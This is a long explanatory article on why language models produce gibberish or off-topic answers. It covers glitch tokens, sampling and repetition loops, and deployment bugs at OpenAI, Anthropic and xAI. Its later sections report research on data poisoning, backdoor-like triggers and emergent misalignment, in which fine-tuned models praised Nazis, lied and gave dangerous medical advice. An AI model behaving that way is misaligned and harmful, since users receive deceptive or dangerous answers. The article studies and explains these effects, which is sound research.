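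The vocabulary doesn't show how common a phrase was in the model's training text, because the phrase could be over-represented in the sample used to build the vocabulary and almost absent from the training text.

Miyashita scored every token in gpt-oss-120b, which shares GPT-4o's polluted tokens, by the approximate size of its row in the last layer. The average score was 9.95. Reserved tokens that stand for no text scored about 0.63, and a dense cluster of Chinese gambling and lottery phrases scored about 0.87. If low scores mean little training, these results suggest that the model had hardly seen those phrases in its training text.

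This is only suggestive. Miyashita hasn't checked the score against a list of known glitch tokens, and in a small Qwen model the lowest-scoring tokens include the Thai words for "that", "have" and "all", which are common in Thai. He also attributes the offensive word groups in that model to over-representation, so even within his study, unwanted vocabulary has more than one proposed cause.

Both readings could be correct if OpenAI filtered out most of the spam but missed some. The model would then have seen a lottery slogan too few times to learn it well, and nearly always next to other slogans. The slogan would be unfamiliar, like phrase A after the adverts are deleted, but what little the model had learned about it would still be skewed.

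Under-training is a weaker explanation for the gambling phrases in Codex's later output. Training keeps lowering the score of a token that never comes next, which is why Land and Bartolo could identify such tokens by their tiny output probabilities. This fits ChatGPT's inability to produce " SolidGoldMagikarp" even when asked, but not Codex's unprompted lottery slogans. Rarity could still contribute if another fault lowered the scores of ordinary tokens, because a token whose row is nearly all zeros always gets a score close to zero, which can be the highest if all the others are negative.

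### Shortcuts that stop working

Some failures involve both a learned association and a change in the inputs. Suppose an electronics shop fine-tunes an assistant on 100 customer messages that contain the word "charge". 95 are about battery problems and 5 are about payments. The assistant could learn to use the whole message, but it can also get 95% right by offering battery advice whenever "charge" appears. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

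The shop then uses the assistant in its billing department, where 80% of such messages are about payments. The shortcut is now right only 20% of the time, so most customers get fluent, off-topic advice about batteries.

Let $s$ be the word "charge" and $r$ the rest of the message. The right answer to any complete message, $p(y\mid s,r)$, is the same in both departments, so this is covariate shift. But the assistant relies on the word alone, and

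$$p(y\mid s) = \sum_r p(y\mid s,r)\,p(r\mid s)$$

changes because different messages now surround the word. From the word alone, it looks like concept shift. It also fits the definition of a skewed association, because the link between "charge" and batteries matches the training data but not what the customers want.

Changing the data doesn't show which explanation is right. Adding payment messages would help, as the unfamiliar-input explanation predicts. Deleting 90 of the battery messages would also help, because the word would then be equally linked to both subjects, even though nothing was wrong with the deleted messages. A backdoor trigger is also a shortcut, but somebody planted it, and the model does badly when it is present.

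Real training data contain similar accidental patterns. For example, Rao and colleagues' model had apparently learned to associate safe financial advice with long answers. Whether to blame the training examples or the later change in conditions is partly a matter of wording.

### Unfamiliar questions in familiar words

Most unfamiliar questions contain no glitch tokens. People usually ask about obscure subjects in common words, and a model can answer with details from better-known subjects, as with the Maltese physicist. Such an answer is fluent and coherent, but false and perhaps off-topic.

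Even when the input is a glitch token, the reply is often related to it. GPT-3 answered " Skydragon" with "Dragons", among other words. When asked to spell "ispiele", which is most of the German word for "examples", DeepSeek-V3 wrote "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". It seems to have learned roughly what the token means but not how to spell it.

The evasive replies may have a similar explanation. If a token's vector contains almost no information, asking the model to repeat the token is much like asking it to repeat nothing, and "I can't hear you" is a reasonable reply. This is a guess, but it fits Rumbelow and Watkins' finding that many of the strange tokens lie close to the average of all tokens, where little distinguishes one from another.

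Tang and colleagues also tested more practical questions, asking five models about names that contained glitch tokens, with 2,000 tokens sampled from each model. The models answered 43.7% of the questions correctly, and 69.3% after the researchers replaced the tokens with more familiar pieces. Unfamiliar tokens therefore caused many of the failures, but nearly a third of the answers were still wrong. The scores don't show how many wrong answers were incoherent.

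A person might type a name such as "fortawesome" by accident, unlike a secret trigger, so under-trained tokens could explain some strange answers in everyday use. Those answers should recur whenever the token is in the input and become less common when the user spells the name differently. Unfamiliarity is a much less likely cause when a model replies with gibberish to a question in ordinary words.

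## Faults that arise when text is generated

A model trained on clean data with a sound reward can still answer a familiar question with nonsense, because training only sets the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Each time someone uses the model, chips have to compute those probabilities correctly, a sampler has to draw tokens from them, and other software has to assemble the instructions and conversation that the model reads. The best evidence that these steps can go wrong comes from commercial assistants that suddenly began writing gibberish and recovered within days, far too quickly for anyone to have retrained them. Random sampling can also ruin an answer when every step works correctly.

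### Temperature and the long tail of unlikely tokens

Any one absurd token may be extremely improbable, but a vocabulary contains a great many of them. Suppose a model has written "Boil the egg for six" and gives "minutes" a probability of 99%. Another 100,000 tokens share the remaining 1% equally, so each has a chance of one in ten million. At temperature $\theta$, the chance of drawing something other than "minutes" is

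$$\frac{100{,}000 \times (10^{-7})^{1/\theta}}{0.99^{1/\theta} + 100{,}000 \times (10^{-7})^{1/\theta}}.$$

| Temperature | Chance of a token other than "minutes" |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 1 in a billion |
| 0.8 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 1.2 | 13% |
| 1.5 | 68% |

In a simplified example, a modest increase in temperature turns a nearly perfect sentence into incoherent text. The risk is smaller in real text, where much of the probability not given to the most likely word goes to sensible alternatives.

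Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a common safeguard, top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. With a threshold of 0.99, only "minutes" would remain in the example. But if the software raises the temperature to 1.5 before applying the threshold, "minutes" has only 32% of the probability, and nearly all of the absurd tokens remain too.

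### How one unlikely token changes what follows

Once the sampler has drawn a token, the model treats it as given when it computes the next probabilities. These numbers are invented:

| Text so far | Some possible next tokens |
|---|---|
| Boil the egg for | "six" 95%, "ten" 4.9%, "Elvis" 0.1% |
| Boil the egg for six | "minutes" 99% |
| Boil the egg for Elvis | "Presley" 60%, "and" 10%, "minutes" 1% |
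| Boil the egg for Elvis Presley | a comma 50%, "minutes" 0.1% |

In one answer out of a thousand, the sampler draws "Elvis". "Presley" is then a reasonable prediction, and a few tokens later the answer may be about rock and roll. That answer is off-topic even though every probability was sensible given the preceding text.

A random fragment of a word can disrupt the text more than "Elvis", because nothing follows it naturally. The model may then spread its probability over many more tokens, which makes another odd one likely. If each token after the slip has a chance $r$ of returning the text to normal, the nonsense lasts $1/r$ tokens on average. An $r$ of 50% therefore produces a stray word or two, while an $r$ of 1% produces about a hundred tokens of nonsense. Anthropic reports that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

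### Repetition loops

Much human text repeats itself. Names recur, songs have choruses, and the rows of a table look alike, so a model learns that a phrase already in the text is likely to come up again. This is usually helpful, but the text includes the model's own output, so a phrase it has just generated can become more likely to appear again.

Imagine that a model has written "Let it cool." and has a 5% chance of writing it again immediately. After two copies, the chance of another is 50%, and each further copy halves the chance of stopping, so the next figures are 75%, 87.5% and so on. Once there are two copies, the chance that the loop never ends is

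$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{7}{8}\times\frac{15}{16}\times\cdots \approx 0.29.$$

If the chance of repetition had stayed at 50%, the model would have added one more copy on average before generating something else. It gets stuck in a loop because each repetition makes another more likely.

Greedy decoding makes repetition loops worse because it always picks the most probable option. After three copies, that option is to repeat again, so the loop continues until the output limit. A low temperature has a milder version of the same effect. If there is only one alternative, a 75% chance of repeating at a temperature of 1 becomes 90% at 0.5 and 63% at 2. Turning the temperature down to prevent gibberish can therefore make loops more likely.

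These faults can arise without any bad documents in the training data, but training still determines how quickly the chance of repeating rises and how readily the model ends an answer. The poisoned version of GPT-4o shows that a developer or attacker can make a model less likely to end its answers.

### How much of a model's error varies

These examples show how chance could spoil an answer, but not how often it does. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something related. They gave the same model the same question many times, then separated the errors that recurred from those that varied:

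$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{total variance}}{\text{total error}},$$

where the totals run over all the questions in a test. Error-incoherence is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake on a question, and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Each attempt at a four-option multiple-choice question can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. The error is the average squared distance between the attempts and the correct answer, written the same way. The variance is the average squared distance between the attempts and their own average.

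| Ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 A, 6 B | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| 4 A, 2 B, 2 C, 2 D | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |

The last two models are wrong equally often, but one keeps making the same mistake. Hägele and colleagues use a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence for their main results, and report similar results with the squared version.

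Error-incoherence measures how inconsistent a model's errors are across repeated attempts, not whether its text makes sense. It is high when a model argues fluently for B on one attempt and for C on the next, and zero when a model answers every question with "seventy seventy seventy".

The researchers tested three commercial models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini) and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI system should behave, such as whether it would accept being switched off. They generally collected at least 30 attempts per question, each with a different random seed. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt, so not all of the variation came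 from the sampler.

Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned more or took more actions. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence despite similar accuracy.

Length itself may still not cause the incoherence. When the researchers told the models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model's reasoning has already gone wrong.

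Model size had mixed effects on error-incoherence. As the Qwen3 models got larger, it fell on easy general-knowledge questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors. For example, if squared bias falls from 8 to 2 while variance falls from 4 to 2, total error drops from 12 to 4, but error-incoherence, which is variance's share of that total, rises from 33% to 50%. Something similar happened when the researchers trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias and variance both fell as these models got larger, but bias fell faster.

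Averaging several answers reduces the part of the error that varies between answers. In an experiment with 320 o4-mini answers per science question, averaging $E$ of them divided the variance by about $E$ and left the bias unchanged. This works for questions with a fixed list of options, but it can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues say they didn't investigate why error-incoherence rises, by experiment or in theory. Most of their tasks had a known right answer, because bias can't be measured without one. On open-ended questions about AI behaviour, they could measure only how much the answers differed. They believe the rewards behind their tasks matched what people wanted, and worry that consistent errors would dominate where a reward is wrong. OpenAI's accidental bonus for goblins was a wrong reward, so the results don't carry over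 to it.

### Why variation doesn't clear the training data

Hägele and colleagues' method can't show that errors which vary from one attempt to the next come from the sampler, or that only recurring errors come from training. In classical statistics, researchers estimate variance by retraining a model on different samples of data. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed, so its training could have shaped both kinds of error.

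A model poisoned to write random characters after a trigger would also produce something different on every attempt. The multiple-choice version makes this easy to calculate. If planted data teach a model to choose evenly among $K$ options, then

$$\text{bias}^2 = \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^2 + (K-1)\times\frac{1}{K^2} = 1-\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \text{variance} = 1-\frac{1}{K}.$$

Error-incoherence, the share of error that counts as variance, is 50% regardless of the number of options. But if the model would have answered correctly without the planted documents, retraining it without them would remove all of the error, including the half that counts as variance.

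The inference also fails in the other direction. Greedy decoding with working software gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, so a loop triggered by an accident of wording will recur on every attempt and have an error-incoherence of zero.

### Software faults in ChatGPT and Claude

Output that changes while the model stays the same is much better evidence against a data fault. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT users began receiving answers that started normally and then turned to nonsense. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT gone berserk giving nonsensical responses* quotes one user who asked, "Is my GPT having a stroke?"

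OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the nonsensical outputs to an update meant to improve the service. Some of the kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics chips, gave incorrect results in certain configurations. The model therefore picked slightly wrong numbers for its tokens, which produced word sequences that made no sense. Seven minutes after announcing an investigation, OpenAI announced that it had found the problem, and its engineers fixed the software within a day. The company doesn't explain why small errors ruined whole passages, but this would happen if each error made further errors more likely.

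Anthropic reported that on 25 August 2025 it deployed a faulty configuration to Claude servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code sometimes contained obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

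Customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms did not have the problem that produced the Thai greeting, even though they used the same models. This is close to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that training data was not the cause. Someone who saw only the greeting might reasonably have suspected polluted training data, as with the gambling slogans in Codex.

A separate change on the same day exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. To save time, the sampler used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and the bug sometimes made that method return completely wrong results. The method could leave out the most probable token. If "minutes" has a probability of 99% and disappears from the list, every remaining token becomes 100 times as likely.

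With this bug, the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Failure could depend on which operations had run beforehand or whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models, but couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4. The company reversed the change model by model and switched to an exact method.

Anthropic had seen a related problem in December 2024, when its software occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. That setting should prevent unlucky draws, but a faulty sampler can still choose the wrong token. A software fault could therefore explain the stray tokens that the developer saw GPT-5.2 add at temperature zero, although Anthropic's bug is no evidence that OpenAI had one.

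A problem that keeps happening to one person can also come from the way requests are routed, rather than from the model. In a third fault, Anthropic's software sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users kept getting poor answers while others noticed nothing.

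The companies wrote these accounts themselves, and outsiders can't inspect the servers. But the faults began with a software change and ended when engineers undid or repaired it, which is hard to explain if the training data were to blame. The incidents are much weaker evidence about what causes most strange outputs. A fault that hits many users at once gets noticed and investigated, but if a model learned to insert an odd token once in a million answers, probably no one would ever publicly explain why.

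### Changed instructions in Grok

Software can also change a model's output by changing the model's input. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept mentioning claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users of X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it did so even in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of someone who asked about the salary of the baseball player Max Scherzer and got a reply about attacks on white farmers.

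In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had been made to Grok's prompt early that morning. The prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives along with each user's message, and the new version told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change. The company also promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from editing them without review. Platformer reported that the replies had stopped within a few hours.

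Grok's replies were off-topic but coherent. If xAI's account is right, the fault was in the instructions, which the model followed as post-training had taught it to do. Somebody changed Grok's behaviour on purpose, but this wasn't poisoning as defined here, because they didn't change the training data.

A similar incident in July 2025 produced fluent and much more harmful text. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes replies with Nazi references, some unprompted. xAI blamed an update that activated old instructions and exposed Grok to extremist posts on X for 16 hours. The company fixed the problem by removing the old code. NDTV's *We deeply apologise* quotes xAI as saying the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

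### Cases from 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic traced another set of complaints to the software around its models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company's programming assistant became "forgetful and repetitive". When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save time. Because of a bug, it went on deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had done things. The model repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

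This kind of repetition can occur without the feedback that drives a loop, because a model without access to its reasons for a step may repeat it. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after releasing it. The company also removed a new instruction to keep answers short, after finding that it had contributed to a 3% drop on one of its tests.

Other recent cases have no published cause. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) reproduces a notice from OpenAI about a fault on 14 August. For about ten hours, some requests to GPT-5.6 Terra returned malformed answers or unexpected content. The short duration suggests a software fault, but in the notice OpenAI said only that it was working on a mitigation.

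The following week, some Grok Lite users received word salad. One asked for a PDF and, according to Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time*, got a reply that began "match it without and your they and two for planets". TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web* reports that answers typically started sensibly and then became incoherent, that the mobile apps seemed unaffected, and that complaints had stopped by Friday. Reloading the page usually helped, but some users still got gibberish after several attempts, according to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*.

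Grok's account on X called this a "rare temporary generation glitch". As Gizmodo points out, a chatbot's explanation of its own malfunction is very weak evidence, and xAI gave no technical explanation. The sudden start, the quick recovery and the normal behaviour of the apps make a software fault more likely. But Grok Lite may use a different model from the other versions, so xAI could have released a faulty model and quietly replaced it.

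## Whether bad training data produces nonsense or fluent misbehaviour

If bad training data explains incoherent and off-topic output, training a model on bad data should make it write more of both. In the best-known experiments with harmful data, the models instead gave clear answers that were dangerous or cruel. But the published rates leave out incoherent answers, so they don't measure how much nonsense the models also wrote.

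### Insecure code and harmful answers

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code. The answers in the training data contained security flaws that the users hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The researchers then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming.

*Conditional misalignment*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the questions resembled programming tasks. Betley's team called this "emergent misalignment", meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026.

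The team also trained two control models, one on secure answers to the same requests and the other on the same insecure answers, but with users asking for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither model became broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect.

Betley's team suggested that when a user asks for insecure code, the answer makes sense without assuming that the assistant is malicious. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this might work. Suppose a model has learned to imitate 99 helpful writers for every malicious one. Helpful writers answer an ordinary request with insecure code 1% of the time, and malicious writers do so 50% of the time. After one insecure answer, the odds that the writer is malicious are

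$$\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{0.50}{0.01}\approx 0.51,$$

which is a probability of about 34%. If the user asks for insecure code, both kinds of writer supply it equally often, and the probability stays at 1%. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but it shows how the same code could teach a model different things.

The classroom control later showed some misalignment. GPT-4.1, trained on the same classroom data, gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers worded the questions like a teacher's request. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%.

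The rate of misaligned answers also varies widely. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 57.7% of the time after training on about 4,500 insecure examples, but 35.8% of the time in a near-repeat with about 5,900. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), six measurements from three training runs on insecure code range from 1.75% to 5.25%. Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data.

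### Bad advice in ordinary English

A model trained on insecure code may answer an ordinary question with a program, which makes its conversation harder to study. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) used text datasets instead. *Activation Oracles* (2025) lists their three subjects as bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. These datasets produced more misalignment than insecure code did, and the answers were more coherent.

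Other researchers have found large effects with similar data. Saxena reports baseline misalignment rates of 9.5% to 23.5% in three models trained on Turner's medical examples. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its misalignment rate from 0% to 40.7%.

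A typical misaligned answer is easy to read. When a user said they were bored, one of Saxena's models recommended large amounts of stimulants such as caffeine. The advice is bad, but it responds to what the user said.

More obvious mistakes in the training data don't seem to make models more misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares models trained on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. All the subjects caused similar rates of misalignment, higher than insecure code did, and subtle errors caused slightly more than obvious ones. The researchers think the advice caused more misalignment than the code because of how they generated the advice, not because of something special about code.

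Mixing ordinary data in with the bad can suppress the effect. In *Activation Oracles*, half of the training data was ordinary chat, and five of the six models showed negligible misalignment. But mixing may only hide the behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, a version of GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was told to format them as a Python string.

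This resembles a backdoor that nobody planted. A user who happened to include the right cue might see the model's behaviour change suddenly, though the answers would still be readable.

### Bird names from another century

Training data can cause strange behaviour without containing any harmful advice. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study in which researchers fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century, even when the subject wasn't birds. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

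The calculation about malicious writers suggests a possible reason. Most writers who consistently use old bird names lived long ago, so the names are evidence of when the writer lived. The model may have learned to imitate a writer from that period on other subjects too.

In the same study, the researchers trained a model on 90 harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner, none of which identified him on its own. *Conditional misalignment* reports that the questions about Hitler all asked for answers in an unusual format, and that the training set also contained 3,000 ordinary examples. When users asked for that format, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to other questions 11% of the time.

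These results make the data explanation more plausible in one respect, because a strange answer doesn't have to resemble any document in the fine-tuning set. Searching the bird data for "telegraph" would probably find nothing. But the model answered in coherent sentences, and its answer about the telegraph was on topic.

### What researchers leave out of the count

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as "coherent, goal-directed misbehavior". By that definition, gibberish can't count as emergent misalignment even if bad data caused it. The usual filter also excludes gibberish, by dropping answers that score about 50 or less for coherence. Excluding it is reasonable when researchers want to know whether a model has become malicious, because random words can look harmful to a judge. But the finding that misaligned answers are coherent then follows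 partly from the definition and the filter.

The filter can also remove off-topic answers. Saxena instructs the judge to score text 0 if it is "nonsensical, irrelevant, incomprehensible". Saxena attributes this prompt to Turner's team, but Gupta and colleagues, who say they followed the same method, print a different prompt that doesn't mention irrelevance. An off-topic answer removed in one study could therefore be kept in another.

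In *Conditional misalignment*, another filter removes much of the evidence that the fine-tuning topic comes up in unrelated conversations. The researchers discarded answers containing substantial Python code from models trained on insecure code. For models trained on a mixture of ordinary recipes and fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, they discarded answers that were recipes or focused on preparing food, unless the question directly asked for that.

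The researchers wanted to know whether a model trained on poisonous recipes had become harmful in other conversations, not whether it could produce another poisonous recipe. With 20% poisonous fish recipes in its training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip.

A recipe offered to a bored traveller, or a program offered to someone who wants to make money quickly, is the kind of off-topic output at issue. The prompt for the alignment judge includes a label for Python code unrelated to the question, with the note "Our models sometimes do this." This is direct evidence that a fine-tuning topic can appear in unrelated conversations, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

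Even the number of discarded answers would be an unreliable measure of intrusion. One test question asks the model to choose guests for a seafood dinner party, so a sensible answer might well discuss the food. Code is also a more reasonable response when the model is told to format its answer as a Python string. Somebody would have to read the discarded answers to decide which were off-topic.

The filters can also make two very different models look the same. In this invented example, each model gives 1,000 answers:

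| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 100 | 20 |
| Sensible answers | 900 | 180 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 500 |
| Unrelated Python code | 0 | 300 |
| Misalignment rate after filtering | 10% | 10% |

Model B is nearly useless, but it has the same misalignment rate as Model A if the researchers discard the gibberish and code. Its rate would be 2% if they divided by all 1,000 answers instead, as Saxena's description suggests they did. Saxena's finance and sports rates are also all multiples of 1.25%, as they would be with a fixed total of 80 answers, although the paper gives the total as 400.

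The papers also treat refusals differently. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) excludes them from the count, while *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* counts them as fully aligned. If a model refuses half of the questions, the two methods could give misalignment rates that differ by a factor of two.

The measured misalignment rate can also depend on the exact cut-off. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored answers from a model trained on legal data, the rate was 42.00% if an alignment score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned and 26.87% if it didn't. Averaging the judge's possible scores removed the difference.

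### Recovering the discarded answers

A few studies report enough to calculate how many answers the coherence filter removed. Besides training the small Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, Gupta and colleagues separately trained it on harmless answers that mentioned manure, stool samples and similar subjects. The judge rated 1,039 of the second model's 1,200 answers as coherent, so the filter removed the other 161.

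*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives the coherent share for one fine-tuned model directly. For its insecure-code models, it gives only average coherence scores, but these are enough to set an upper limit. If a share $s$ of the answers scored 50 or less and no answer scored more than 100, the average can't exceed

$$50s + 100(1-s) = 100 - 50s.$$

The lowest average was 93.23, so $s$ can be at most 13.5%, provided that the average included every answer.

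| Training data | Misaligned | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Unpopular aesthetic preferences | 5.9% of coherent answers | 23.5% of all answers |
| Harmless answers about excrement | 4.5% of coherent answers | 13.4% of all answers |
| Insecure code, six measurements | 1.75% to 5.25% | At most about 14% |
| The strongly misaligned model in *Persona Subspace* | 27.7% | 0% |

The most misaligned model gave no incoherent answers in 2,100 attempts, which shows that a model can become badly misaligned without writing gibberish. The researchers caution that its scores aren't on the same scale as those elsewhere in their paper, so it isn't directly comparable with the insecure-code models.

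Models trained on the two harmless datasets have the highest known rates of incoherence. Their misalignment rates are also similar to the 4.01% that Gupta and colleagues say another team found after training on misaligned code. So harmful training data isn't necessary for either incoherence or misalignment. Gupta and colleagues suggest that unusual fine-tuning data may weaken a model's safety training or its general abilities.

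However, the original model's score is missing, and a small model may write some nonsense even without fine-tuning when it is sampled, as here, at a temperature of 1 with no unlikely tokens removed. Comparing the two fine-tuned models helps a little, because they started from the same model and answered the same questions. But the aesthetic dataset had 5,000 examples and the excrement dataset had 200. With three passes through the data and 16 examples per update, the aesthetic model received about 940 updates and the other about 40. The aesthetic model's extra incoherence may have come from this longer training rather than from the content of its data.

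*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* also suggests that the intensity of training matters. At the default learning rate, which controls the size of each update, insecure code caused "substantial output degradation" in Llama and Phi-4 models. The researchers halved the rate for those models but kept the same data, so the data alone didn't determine whether the output degraded. Lowering the rate was sensible for studying misalignment, but it removed some of the incoherence before anyone applied a filter.

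### Models reproduce the form of their training data

Taken together with the planted gibberish and endless answers described earlier, the experiments show a fairly consistent pattern:

| Training data | Change in the output |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | Gibberish after the trigger |
| A very long, repetitive answer | Repetition up to the output limit |
| Insecure code | Fluent harmful answers, and sometimes unrelated Python code |
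| Recipes, including poisonous ones | Fluent harmful answers, and apparently some unwanted recipes |
| Bad advice in ordinary English | Fluent harmful answers |
| Outdated bird names | Fluent answers that seem to come from the 19th century |

The simplest explanation is that a model reproduces the form of the text it was trained on. A sentence of bad medical advice is still good English, so training on it doesn't teach the model to write ungrammatically. Training on random characters teaches the model to produce them, and training on many programs can make it more likely to write a program when a user wanted conversation. The wording of the gambling slogans in Codex's output also fits this explanation.

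The classroom control used the same insecure code and mostly didn't produce the effect, so the form of the training answers doesn't explain why the model's fluent answers are harmful. The model must also have learned from how the answer related to the request. It could write harmful prose without seeing any in the fine-tuning data because it had already learned to write prose in earlier training.

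The pattern also has exceptions. The planted harmful chats of 2024 were readable but led to incoherent text, and so did insecure code when the learning rate was too high. The first result may be due to weak models, but in the second case, training may have damaged the model's ability to write. If so, equally intense training on other unusual but harmless text should produce similar nonsense.

A more direct test would train copies of one model on the same bad advice, either as normal sentences or with the words in random order. Researchers could give each copy the same number of updates, then count every answer, including the incoherent and off-topic ones. If incoherence depends on the form of the training text, the scrambled advice should produce far more gibberish.

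## How to find the cause of a strange output

The experiments described so far start with known training data and look at what the model writes, but someone who has received a strange answer has to work backwards from the output to its cause. It makes sense to start with the easiest tests, since they may point to a cause other than training data before anyone has to search that data.

### Tests that need only the model

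The cheapest test is to send exactly the same input again, many times, with the same settings. If the strange output has probability $p$ on each attempt, the number of attempts that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

$$n = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For an output that appears 5% of the time, $n$ is 59. For one that appears 0.01% of the time, it is about 30,000. Twenty normal answers in a row are therefore good evidence against a frequent fault but almost no evidence against a rare one.

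The next step is to remove everything around the question, including the system instructions, the earlier conversation and any search results. If the strange output stops, something in the removed text was necessary for it, as with Grok's altered prompt. This doesn't rule out training as a cause, because an instruction can also bring out a learned habit, as the "Nerdy" instruction did with the goblins.

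If the model's weights (its trained parameters) are available, the user can run them on another company's servers with the same input, temperature and other settings. When one system produces gibberish and the other doesn't, as happened with DeepSeek's R1, training can't explain the difference.

The user can also shorten or reword the input. Deleting half of it, then half of what remains, would find a single phrase that causes the problem in a 100-word message in about seven steps, with several attempts at each step. Spelling that phrase differently can split it into different tokens. If the model then answers normally, an under-trained token is the likely cause, but the test can't rule out a backdoor that responds only to an exact string, because the new spelling would disable that too.

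None of these tests identifies a training document. That requires access to the training data.

### Searching the training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool for searching the training data of OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the largest of the three models it covered at launch, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training. It takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

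The tool is fast because the researchers indexed the training text in advance. The index sorts every position in the text by the tokens that follow it, much as a dictionary sorts words. A search can then halve the remaining positions at each step, so about 42 steps are enough for 4.6 trillion positions.

The tool starts at each token in the model's answer and finds the longest run of tokens that appears word for word in the training data. It keeps the runs made of the rarest tokens, about 23 for a 450-token answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword formula that gives more weight to rare words.

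Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that the matching documents caused the output. A model can produce a common phrase without having seen any particular page that contains it. Even when a phrase is rare, a match doesn't explain why the model produced it in that context. For the lottery slogans in Codex's output, it would be useful to know how often such slogans follow text that resembles file editing in the training data.

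A failed search doesn't rule out the training data as the cause either. If planted documents contain random characters, the model will write new random characters that match none of them. The tool also ignores runs that begin or end partway through a word, so it would miss much of this gibberish. A search for the trigger in the user's input would be more useful.

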